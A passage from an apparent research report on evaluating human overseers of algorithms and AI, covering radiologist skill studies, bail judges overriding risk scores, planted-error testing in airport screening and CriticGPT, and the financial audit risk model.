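Chan and colleagues then simulated what would happen if every radiologist had average skill but still weighed the two harms in their own way. Variation in diagnosis rates fell by 39% and variation in miss rates by 78%. When they instead had every radiologist weigh the harms the same way and left skill unchanged, variation in diagnosis rates fell by 29%, and variation in miss rates did not change significantly. An evaluator who assumed that radiologists differed only in caution would therefore have been wrong about the cause of most of the variation in miss rates.

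Older radiologists and those who read more chest X-rays tended to be more skilled. The more skilled radiologists also spent longer on their reports but wrote shorter ones, so some of the skill estimated by the model may be effort.

### Why a less skilled reader may rightly flag more

If a miss is 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm, less skilled radiologists should diagnose more people than skilled ones do. At that ratio, a radiologist should diagnose anyone whose chance of having pneumonia is above 1 / (1 + 6.7), or about 13%. A skilled radiologist can tell that most patients are well below that level, while a less skilled one is left with many patients who might have a 15% or 20% chance, and should diagnose them all.

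With a prevalence of 5.1%, which is Chan and colleagues' estimate, and the average view of the harms, their model gives roughly these results:

| Per 1,000 patients, 51 with pneumonia | Skill of 0.93 | Skill of 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed | 95 | 118 |
| Missed | 5 | 15 |
| Wrongly diagnosed | 49 | 82 |

Both radiologists are doing the best they can with what they perceive. If a manager made the less skilled one diagnose only 95 patients, there would be about 20 fewer false alarms but 3.3 more misses. Each miss counts as much as 6.7 false alarms, so the extra misses would be as bad as 22 false alarms, and the rule would do slightly more harm than good.

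In Chan and colleagues' simulations, imposing the same threshold on every radiologist also made overall results worse. Letting the threshold vary with skill helped a little, while improving the skill of the weakest quarter of radiologists helped much more. If an overseer flags more AI outputs than colleagues do, managers should therefore be careful about telling that person to flag fewer. The extra flags may be a sensible response to uncertainty, and better training or tools could reduce them without causing more misses.

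This pattern depends on how harmful each kind of error is and on how skilled the readers are. A reader who could barely distinguish sick patients from healthy ones would have too little evidence to put anyone's chance of being sick above 13%, and would do best to diagnose nobody.

### What the X-ray study assumes

Chan and colleagues can check for missed pneumonia only in patients who were not diagnosed with it. Once a patient takes antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia, so the researchers calculate false alarms using the subtraction above. They can find the direction of the difference between two radiologists without knowing the prevalence of pneumonia, but they need the prevalence to calculate each radiologist's catch rate and false-alarm rate. From the data alone, they can only place the prevalence between 1.5% and 7.4%. The figure of 5.1% and the estimates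 of individual skill rely on the model's assumption that illness and perception follow bell curves.

Some patients with missed pneumonia never return, or go to a hospital outside the system. If every miss is equally likely to be recorded, losing these cases moves the slope towards zero but can't make a negative slope positive. The results were similar when Chan and colleagues looked only at patients who rely heavily on veterans' hospitals, or counted only misses that led to a hospital stay. Pneumonia that develops after the X-ray can't explain the positive slope either, because a radiologist who diagnoses more people leaves fewer undiagnosed patients who could develop it later and be counted as misses.

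The doctor who ordered the X-ray makes the final diagnosis using the radiologist's report, so "skill" includes how clearly the radiologist writes as well as how well they read the image. The threshold is also hard to interpret, because a radiologist who overestimates their own accuracy could behave like one who worries less about missed diagnoses.

An organization that uses AI could apply the same test by randomly assigning AI outputs to overseers and recording which approved outputs later turn out to be faulty. It would not need to know whether each rejected output was wrong. The test would require many cases, and errors would have to be equally likely to come to light no matter who approved them. If subtle errors take years to surface, an overseer who misses only those may seem better than they are.

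### Selective labels: outcomes that decisions hide

Bail judges decide whether people who have been arrested wait for trial at home or in jail. In many American courts, judges see an algorithm's recommendation and its estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new offense. They may override the recommendation, so they oversee a simple kind of AI.

It is hard to tell whether judges' overrides are right, because we can see what people do after release but never learn what those who were detained would have done. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), because earlier decisions select which cases have a known outcome. The X-ray study had the same problem, since it was unknown whether patients who received a diagnosis actually had the condition.

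D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from lending. If a loan officer approved a loan that an AI would have refused, the repayment record shows who was right, but there is no such record if the officer refused a loan that the AI would have approved.

Suppose an algorithm would release all of 100 defendants, but judges released only 80, and eight of those went on to miss court or reoffend. The misconduct rate under the algorithm could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the 20 detained defendants would have done either, to 28%, if all of them would have. We can't assume that the 20 resemble the 80, because the judges presumably had reasons for detaining them. Adjusting for age and criminal record won't fully solve this if some of those reasons are missing from the data, a problem called unobserved confounding that Rambachan, Coston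 and Kennedy (2022) study.

When cases are assigned at random, a very lenient judge's releases show the outcomes of many people whom stricter judges would have detained. Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method starts with the people a lenient judge released and has the algorithm detain the riskiest of them until it is as strict as another judge. The algorithm and the stricter judge can then be compared on known outcomes.

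### Measuring how well judges override an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges worked in rotating shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges nearly at random. The algorithm gave each defendant scores from 1 to 6 and recommended detention for those with the highest score for new offenses. Judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations.

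A judge may override the algorithm out of leniency or because they think its risk score for a defendant is wrong. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they work out what the misconduct rate would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking but prefers a different cutoff will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm at that release rate, so any difference must come from ranking defendants differently.

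Suppose a judge and the algorithm would each release 800 of 1,000 defendants, including 700 of the same people. The other 100 people the judge releases commit 25 offenses, while the other 100 the algorithm would have released would commit 15. The judge's misconduct rate is then 10 / 800, or 1.25 percentage points, higher than the algorithm's. This difference measures whether the judge's overrides help overall, not how many of the algorithm's mistakes the judge caught. A judge could correct many mistakes and still do worse than the algorithm by introducing more.

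The comparison requires an estimate of how many detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. For each cutoff on the risk score, Angelova and colleagues calculated the share of defendants below it whom each judge released, and the share of those released who committed misconduct. They fitted a line through the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone below the cutoff were released. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line did not have to extend far for those defendants. Because cases were assigned at random, the lenient judges' results could be used to estimate what would have happened if the other judges had released more defendants.

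This greatly affects what the data can show. If Angelova and colleagues assumed only that the detained defendants' outcomes fell between the best and worst possible, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of six percentage points. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10%, about six of the 62 judges, did better than the algorithm, but the individual estimates are too noisy to identify them reliably.

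About 69% of the judges also did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. It depends on the misconduct rate if everyone were released, which Angelova and colleagues put at 14.7%, or 13.5% with a more flexible line. The actual rate among people released was 15.9%. (Releasing everyone would lower the rate but not the total. With 83% of defendants released, there were about 13 people with misconduct per 100 defendants, compared with an estimated 15 if nobody were detained.)

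The judges' performance was fairly stable. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and the correlation between performance in the two halves was 0.64 after they allowed for noise. Their measure therefore seems to capture something lasting about each judge, not just luck.

This may not be entirely skill at predicting misconduct. The law in this city requires judges to consider only that risk, but some may have other aims. For example, a judge who worries mainly about violence might accept more missed court dates. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm hardly changed, at 91%. It was at least 74% in every group of defendants they examined, whether grouped by race, age, education or severity of charge.

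Judges can also affect what happens after release. The better judges were more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment (by 9.3 percentage points) and supervision before trial (by 12.8 points). If those requirements work, some of the better judges' advantage may come from helping people stay out of trouble, and the method would count this as better prediction.

### What the better judges did differently

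Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into those who almost certainly did worse than the algorithm and the rest, whom they call high-skill. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar risk scores. Experience, gender, race and political party did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this was the only one of several characteristics with a significant result and could be a coincidence.

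Both groups also used the algorithm's inputs, such as age and prior arrests, in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from these inputs and estimated the outcomes if the judges had followed the predictions. These outcomes were nearly identical for the two groups and slightly worse than the algorithm's. The high-skill judges' actual decisions led to better outcomes than their predicted ones, while the low-skill judges' actual decisions led to worse outcomes.

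Some of that contrast is expected, because Angelova and colleagues used misconduct rates to form the groups. But if the groups used the recorded inputs in the same way, the difference between them must come largely from information the algorithm lacked, or from what judges did after deciding to release someone.

The judges' use of the reports on each defendant fits this explanation. The low-skill judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely than the high-skill judges to release people with warning signs that did predict it, such as a pretrial officer's note that the person might be a threat to others. In a survey, they also gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money.

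The low-skill judges also seemed to overreact to news. After a defendant awaiting trial was arrested for a serious violent crime, these judges became 5.6 percentage points less likely to release other defendants over the next four shifts. The high-skill judges' release rate barely changed. The arrest provided almost no information about the new defendants, and another judge had usually released the person arrested.

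Public pressure can similarly shift thresholds. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to their usual behavior. Misconduct rates changed little. An evaluator who treated agreement with the algorithm as a sign of good oversight would have wrongly concluded that oversight had temporarily improved.

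### Randomizing the algorithm's advice

Researchers can randomly decide which cases come with an algorithm's advice instead of relying on how courts assign judges. Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (2024) did this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a trial of another bail risk score. The advice did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judges with the risk score or a large language model made decisions less accurate.

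The first of these results is better supported than the second. Random assignment gives the cases with and without advice the same expected share of people who would commit misconduct if released. The subtraction from the X-ray study therefore works here too, and the trial can measure the difference in correct and mistaken detentions between the two groups without knowing what every detained person would have done. D'Amour explains that a comparison with the algorithm alone can produce only a range, because nobody sees the outcomes of people whom the judge detained and the algorithm would have released.

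The second result and Angelova and colleagues' finding that most judges did worse than an algorithm could both be right, though they seem to conflict. The two studies examined different risk scores and asked different questions. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated an algorithm's decisions as they stood, including how many people it would detain. An algorithm that ranks people well but has a badly chosen cutoff could do better than judges in the first comparison and worse in the second.

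Neither study shows whether judges or algorithms are better in general. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider research and concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

### Hiring managers who overrule a test

Many workplaces have records of people overruling an algorithm but do not assign cases to them at random. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a computer-scored test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whomever they preferred. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant while passing over a green one, or a red applicant while passing over a green or yellow one. They divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible with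 the same applicants and number of jobs, so that managers would not appear to overrule the test unusually often just because they had few green applicants.

Managers made 22% of the possible exceptions on average. The test seemed useful, because employees hired after its introduction stayed about 25% longer. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even compared with other managers at the same location. If managers had overruled the test only when they had information it lacked, we would expect those who made more exceptions to hire people who stayed longer.

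This is weaker evidence about skill than the X-ray and bail studies provide. Managers did not receive applicants at random, so those who made many exceptions may have had worse applicants in ways the colors don't show. Hoffman and colleagues also couldn't see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. Jobs that good applicants turn down may also be jobs people leave quickly. Adjusting for location and the local job market reduces these problems but can't remove them the way random assignment would.

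The hiring result is also an average, so some managers who often overruled the test may have been good at it. How often a bail judge overrode the algorithm did not significantly predict whether the judge did better or worse than it, so an override rate is a poor substitute for checking whether the overrides were right.

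## Airport screeners, code reviewers and physicians: errors planted on purpose

Random assignment makes reviewers' cases comparable, but it doesn't reveal which errors they missed. To find those, researchers have to wait for a patient to return or a released defendant to reoffend, and many errors are never discovered. An evaluator who plants errors in a reviewer's ordinary work knows where they are and can check the same day whether the reviewer caught them.

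### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airport screeners search X-ray images of passengers' bags for bombs, guns and knives, which almost never appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). If the screener flags the bag, the software immediately displays a message that the weapon was fictional. Many countries require the system, and a screener whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

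An airport can estimate a screener's hit rate from bags with planted weapons and the false-alarm rate from all other bags, because real weapons are so rare that almost any flag on those other bags is a false alarm. The false-alarm rate is harder to estimate with AI outputs, because the AI makes errors of its own. Suppose 50 of 1,000 unaltered answers are wrong, and a reviewer flags 25 of those and 35 of the 950 sound ones. An evaluator who assumes that all 1,000 are sound would calculate a false-alarm rate of 6%, but the true rate is 3.7%. To correct this, experts would have to check at least the flagged answers.

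Adrian Schwaninger and colleagues identified three features that make a weapon hard to see in an X-ray image: an unusual viewing angle, overlapping objects, and a cluttered bag. Bolfing, Michel and Schwaninger (2006) used a test of 256 images, half of which contained a gun or knife. Each of 16 weapons appeared in eight versions, covering every combination of easy or difficult angle, little or much overlap, and simple or cluttered bag. Because every combination appears equally often, researchers can measure how much each feature matters.

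At a real checkpoint the combinations are not balanced, because the airport chooses the weapon but not the passengers' bags. A screener who works on long-haul flights may get more clutter than a colleague on a commuter route. Bolfing and Schwaninger (2007) wrote formulas that measure the three features directly from an image. An evaluator can use these to estimate how many weapons each screener should catch and compare that with the number they did catch. A fair comparison may also have to account for screeners' training and age, which *How Image Based Factors and Human Factors Contribute to Threat Detection Performance* (Bolfing, Halbherr and Schwaninger) examined alongside the image features.

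Measuring an individual screener reliably also takes many planted images. Suppose screeners' true catch rates average 80%, with a standard deviation of eight percentage points. If each screener gets 20 planted weapons drawn at random, the reliability of the scores is only about 0.45, so more than half of the variation in scores is noise. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes about 96 images per screener, and 0.9 takes about 216. The image library should also represent everything screeners are supposed to find, since a good score on handguns is little evidence that someone can spot a homemade bomb.

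### People miss more when errors are rare

Planting weapons more often would make it quicker to collect 96 verdicts, but people search differently when targets are common. When the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate rose fourfold, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts.

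Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe later tested radiologists by planting mammograms in their normal work. According to WBUR (2011), the radiologists knew about the experiment but not which scans belonged to it. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. When they read the same 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, in one sitting, they missed 12% of the cancers.

The cancers were the same both times, so case difficulty can't explain the gap. Rarity may not explain all of it, because the radiologists also knew that every case in the second reading was part of a test. Wolfe warned against treating the 30% as a measure of how well the hospital's radiologists perform. The planted cancers may have been easier or harder to see than the ones they usually receive.

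The effect may be even larger for very rare targets. Mitroff and Biggs analyzed a game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare and common items were different objects, though, so some of the rare ones may have been harder to recognize.

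Most of the evidence suggests that when targets are rare, people's threshold for flagging changes but their ability to tell targets from harmless objects does not. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches where 1–30% of the images contained a target and searches where about half did. Thresholds were 1.80 standard deviations higher when targets were rare. The difference in d′, which measures the ability to tell targets from harmless objects, was only 0.13 standard deviations (interval −0.11 to 0.37). Professionals and novices did not differ significantly in how far their thresholds moved.

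The direction of this shift is better established than its size. Small studies found larger shifts than big ones, which often means that small studies with unimpressive results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons. Few of the studies tested prevalence below 1%, the level typical of baggage and cancer screening.

A measured threshold can also reflect behavior that has little to do with weighing evidence, such as ending a search too soon or not paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and concluded that inattention causes most misses of rare targets. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors with 10% false alarms, then starts passing one case in five without really looking. The two rates drop to 64% and 8%, so d′ falls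 from 2.1 to 1.8 and c rises from 0.2 to 0.5, although the reviewer judges the other cases exactly as before. If such lapses were much more common when targets are rare, d′ should fall too, but Caruso and colleagues found no clear sign of that.

### How planting errors changes the search

The section on signal detection described a reviewer with a d′ of 1.68. When 5% of cases are faulty, that reviewer catches only 18% of them at the best threshold. If an evaluator plants enough errors to raise the share to 20%, the reviewer should catch about 51% during the test. The d′ would be the same with or without the planted errors, so the evaluator could report it as a measure of skill, but 51% would be far too high as a forecast of the catch rate in ordinary work.

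One way around this is to plant errors rarely, but measurement then takes longer. If one answer in 100 has a planted error, someone who checks 200 answers a day will need almost ten working weeks to see 96 planted errors. Airports instead plant weapons continually. Because the planted weapons are always part of the job, the score describes the threshold that screeners use in their normal work.

Planting errors permanently could also help people catch real ones. Becker and colleagues asked students to look for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. A T was present in 10% of the ordinary trials. When the researchers mixed in 50 trials that all contained a T, and showed students where it was after each one, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials.

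In a second experiment, 160 students looked for both T and O. If all the extra trials contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. In an eye-tracking experiment, students found 76% of the ordinary targets with extra trials and 68% without, mainly because they less often failed to look at the target at all. Their eyes went first to shapes that resembled the more frequently planted letter, which may explain why they got no better at finding the other one.

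Becker and colleagues interpret this as better discrimination, because false alarms did not increase. The lack of an increase is weak evidence on its own, since false alarms were very rare in these experiments. If the false-alarm rate started at 1%, a lower threshold could raise catches from 68% to 76% while adding only about one false alarm per person over 120 trials. The eye movements are more convincing, because they show students were searching differently.

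An evaluator who plants only invented citations may therefore teach reviewers to look for invented citations. Their scores would improve, but they might catch no more of the AI's arithmetic mistakes. Planting more errors can also increase false alarms. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. The bursts also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting extra cancers into a screening task did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

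### Bugs inserted into ChatGPT's code

OpenAI used planted errors to train and test CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that points out mistakes in code. It paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as though they had caught it in a code review (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The contractors were also supposed to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This rule made the bugs noticeably harder to find, even though OpenAI did not strictly enforce it.

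Other contractors then reviewed the altered code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. They still caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than ChatGPT or CriticGPT did.

The contractors may have been almost as good as the AI critics at recognizing bugs. McAleese and colleagues think people caught fewer mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and then because they lacked some knowledge and the bugs were difficult. A review that lists more problems is more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include imaginary ones, which the AI critics reported far more often than people did. Some of the gap could therefore come from people having a higher threshold for commenting.

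Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than those who worked alone. The assisted contractors caught about as many bugs as the AI critics and reported fewer imaginary ones. On a separate set of bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, other contractors preferred the assisted reviews to the unassisted ones 60% of the time.

The bugs in that separate set were easier for people to find than the inserted ones, and less serious on average. But the set included only bugs that a human rater had already noticed, so it left out any of ChatGPT's own bugs that people had missed. The inserted bugs had the opposite bias, because contractors had tried to make them hard to find. Neither set can show how often people catch ChatGPT's errors in general.

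McAleese and colleagues also looked for natural errors that people had missed. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with its comments, and in 24% of these cases the reviewers agreed the problem was serious. When a second person rated answers that had been called flawless, without AI comments, they rated only 6% similarly poor. Part of the difference must come from selection, since CriticGPT had flagged the answers in the first group. Some of its comments may also have persuaded people of problems that weren't there.

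In a smaller experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two of ChatGPT's solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. The errors were ChatGPT's own, and the test results determined which solution counted as correct. An early AI critic did not significantly help people choose. Success with inserted bugs therefore did not extend to this harder set of natural bugs, although a more capable critic might have done better.

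Training on planted bugs also taught CriticGPT to leave out kinds of error that contractors rarely inserted, so its advantage over ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs than on natural ones. People who train on planted errors could develop the same habit. OpenAI later wrote that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. OpenAI's newer code reviewers can examine a whole project and run the code.

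### The planter's choices affect the score

An AI reviewer's score can depend heavily on which errors the evaluator plants. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports an experiment with errors of varying severity planted in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. Most systems caught a larger share of the more blatant errors. The strongest caught 57–73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest missed almost all errors, even blatant ones. Many of these systems would have scored higher on a test with only blatant errors.

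Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, and together they caught 93. For all seven errors they missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. An evaluator who only inserts mistakes would miss this weakness. Litvak did not measure false alarms.

Few experiments plant errors in an AI's work and ask people to find them. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 people, mostly engineering students, judged an AI's answers to questions about videos. The researchers assigned 13 of them to versions with deliberate errors. These people were less willing to delegate a similar task to the AI. This suggests that the errors had some effect, but it can't show how many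 errors people noticed, because someone can lose trust after spotting one mistake and miss the rest.

### Deference or harder heart sounds?

The heart-sound experiment also used planted errors. Schlicker and colleagues selected 40 recordings, ten for each block, and edited the AI's recommendations by hand so that they were less accurate in each successive block. If the later recordings were harder, participants' accuracy could have fallen without any change in how they treated the AI's advice.

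The researchers tested the recordings beforehand to make the four blocks about equally difficult. Unassisted accuracy also held steady among the 24 participants who judged each recording first, which is better evidence that the blocks were similar in difficulty. With so few people, a small decline could have gone unnoticed, but one as large as the fall in assisted accuracy would probably have shown up.

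In the last block, these participants already saw the wrong image with each sound when making their first judgment, yet their first judgments were about as accurate as before. The mismatch therefore probably didn't make the sounds much harder to classify. It could still have affected how people responded to the advice, and Schlicker and colleagues say they can't separate its effect from that of the AI's declining accuracy.

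The last block gives an unusually direct measure of deference because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong. Its answer differed from a participant's only when the participant was right, so anyone who switched to it gave up a correct answer. After seeing the advice, this group was right 52% of the time, below their unassisted accuracy. If they had been right 75% of the time alone, for example, they would have abandoned almost a third of their correct answers.

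Switching could have been reasonable, because Schlicker and colleagues had told participants that the AI was 96% accurate. If that were true, and a participant who was right 75% of the time disagreed with it, the AI would be right about 89% of the time. Their mistake was to keep believing the 96% figure. With those accuracies, they should have disagreed with the AI on about three recordings in ten, but in the last block they would have disagreed on seven or eight. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's declining reliability without prompting, and 18 did when asked directly about changes.

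Making people judge before they saw the AI's answer did not protect them. In the last block they scored 52%, compared with 65% for people who saw the answer first. Their confidence also fell over the experiment, even before they saw each recommendation, although their unassisted accuracy held steady. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that repeated disagreement led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. The blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue or familiarity with the task may also have contributed.

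So the fall in accuracy mostly reflects deference and the AI's growing number of errors, not harder recordings. It is less clear how well these physicians would catch a real AI's mistakes. A real system probably makes more of its errors on ambiguous recordings, where physicians are also less sure. Schlicker and colleagues chose which recommendations to make wrong, so the planted errors may have fallen on clearer recordings and been easier to overrule. However, few real systems make ten errors in a row.

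### When planted errors measure skill

A reviewer's score on planted errors shows how well they catch an AI's own errors only if the planted errors are about as hard to catch as the natural ones and reviewers can't tell that they were planted.

The first condition is hard to check because nobody has a complete list of the natural errors. Experts can carefully examine a random sample of the AI's outputs, including ones that reviewers approved, and compare the reviewers' catch rates for natural and planted errors. The experts will miss some errors too, and estimating how many remain takes other methods, some of them from financial auditing.

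An evaluator who only wants to rank reviewers can accept a weaker version of this condition. If planted errors are easier than natural ones by the same amount for everyone, the catch rates will be too high but the order will be right. The order can be wrong if the planted errors are of a different kind from the natural ones. A programmer who is good at spotting changed variable names may do very well on planted bugs and still miss a design flaw that the AI introduced.

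The second condition fails if planting leaves traces. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found visible flaws in about one planted image in six. The flaws had little effect on detection compared with other factors, but they could matter more if screeners learned to look for them. For example, a screener who recognized every flawed image and caught 60% of the rest would score 67% overall.

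Planted text can have similar flaws. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to insert contradictions into scientific papers and had people rate 50 of the contradictions. The raters judged that 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences and that 8% sounded obviously AI-written. Scientific prose doesn't always flow well either, so without ratings of unaltered passages from the same papers, it is hard to tell how much the poor fit would help a reviewer spot the planted errors.

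McAleese and colleagues tested whether inserting bugs leaves traces by training language models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled and larger ones did better, so the bugs left no obvious traces. But a model could also succeed by understanding the code and finding the bug, as a good reviewer should. To distinguish detecting edits from finding errors, an evaluator can make harmless edits to some correct answers and plant errors in others. If reviewers flag the harmlessly edited answers more often than untouched ones, they are probably reacting to signs of editing.

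## Financial auditors: estimating errors that nobody found

An evaluator who plants errors knows how many there are to find, but nobody knows how many errors occur naturally. Financial auditors have worked with this problem for decades. They check a company's accounts for material misstatements, which are errors or frauds large enough to matter to investors. If an auditor approves the accounts and nobody later finds anything wrong, the accounts may be correct or may contain a misstatement that everyone missed.

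### The audit risk model

Auditors often describe the chance of such a miss as a product of three risks:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

*AS 1101*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, defines the three terms. The first two describe the client. Inherent risk is how prone the accounts are to a material misstatement before anyone checks them, and control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to prevent or catch it. The third, detection risk, describes the audit. It is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss the misstatement, which is one minus the auditor's catch rate.

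| | Client X | Client Y |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | 80% | 20% |
| Control risk | 50% | 50% |
| Detection risk | 10% | 40% |
| Audit risk | 4% | 4% |

Y's auditor is four times as likely to miss a misstatement as X's, but both clients have a 4% chance of an undetected misstatement. Someone who counted only the failures would think the two auditors were equally good.

Auditors mostly use the formula in reverse, to decide how much checking to do. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* splits detection risk into the risk that broad comparisons of the figures miss a misstatement and the risk that tests of individual transactions miss it. Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%, sets inherent risk at 100% and control risk at 50%, and thinks the broad comparisons would miss 30% of misstatements. The tests of transactions can then miss up to 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%. A lower miss rate would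 require a larger sample.

These inputs are judgments, because nobody can observe how often a company's accounts would have been wrong without its controls, and auditors don't know what they missed. According to the standard, the inputs are subjective assessments and the formula leaves out some relevant factors.

The formula also largely takes the auditor's skill for granted. An auditor can miss a misstatement because the faulty invoice wasn't in the sample, or because they looked at the invoice and didn't notice the fault. The second is part of what auditors call nonsampling risk, and a footnote in the standard assumes that good quality controls make it negligible. An overseer who reads every AI output can miss an error only in this second way. An audit firm could measure how often its auditors overlook faults by giving them all the same file with planted misstatements.

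Another problem, which Leslie (1984) pointed out in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, is that people who rely on an audit want to know how likely the accounts are to be wrong given that the auditor approved them. Audit risk is instead the chance that the accounts are misstated and everyone misses it. In one of Leslie's examples, inherent risk is 75%, control risk is 30% and the auditor misses 10% of what remains, so audit risk is 2.25%. Out of 10,000 sets of accounts, 2,500 never had a misstatement and 225 have one that everybody missed. If the auditor approves only these two groups, 225 of the 2,725 approved sets are wrong, or 8.3%. Leslie leaves out the 5,250 sets where the company's own controls caught the misstatement. If the company corrected these and the auditor approved them too, the figure would be 2.8%. The share of approved AI outputs that are faulty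 likewise depends on both the overseer and how often the AI is wrong.

### Why inspection results do not show average quality

The PCAOB also inspects a selection of finished audits each year. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means the auditor approved the accounts without enough evidence. Across all firms, this share was 39% in 2024, down from 46% in 2023, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

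An audit can have a deficiency without missing an error, because an auditor who checks too little will miss nothing if the client made no mistakes. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, points out in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that the accounts may still be correct when an audit is deficient.

The share of all audits that were deficient may also differ from 39%, because the PCAOB chooses only some of the audits it inspects at random. It chooses most for reasons such as a heightened risk of material misstatement, as it explains in its report on the audit firm Deloitte (PCAOB, 2026). Within an audit, inspectors generally concentrate on complex areas and on those where the PCAOB has found repeated deficiencies.

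Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits, 100 of them risky. If 40% of the risky audits and 5% of the others are deficient, the firm has 85 deficient audits, or 8.5%. If inspectors pick 48 of the risky audits and 16 at random from the whole list, they should find about 21 deficient audits out of 64, or 32%. A second firm with the same standards but fewer risky audits in its sample would look better.

The random selections can be used to avoid this problem. The PCAOB's *Inspection Data for U.S. Global Network Firms* includes a chart of deficiency rates by selection method, for the six largest firms combined. Comparing the rates for random and risk-based selections shows how much choosing risky audits raises the overall rate, but it isn't enough to rank the firms. In the example, 16 random audits would contain between one and two deficient ones on average, and there is about a 24% chance that they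 would contain none. Even the random audits don't give a deficiency rate for all of a firm's work, because inspectors review only parts of each audit. The PCAOB warns that its results do not come from a representative sample and may not be comparable between firms or years.

### Better audits or easier inspections?

The deficiency rate among the "Big Four" firms, which audit most large listed companies, fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* gives 2025 rates of 5% for both Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% for PricewaterhouseCoopers and 13% for KPMG.

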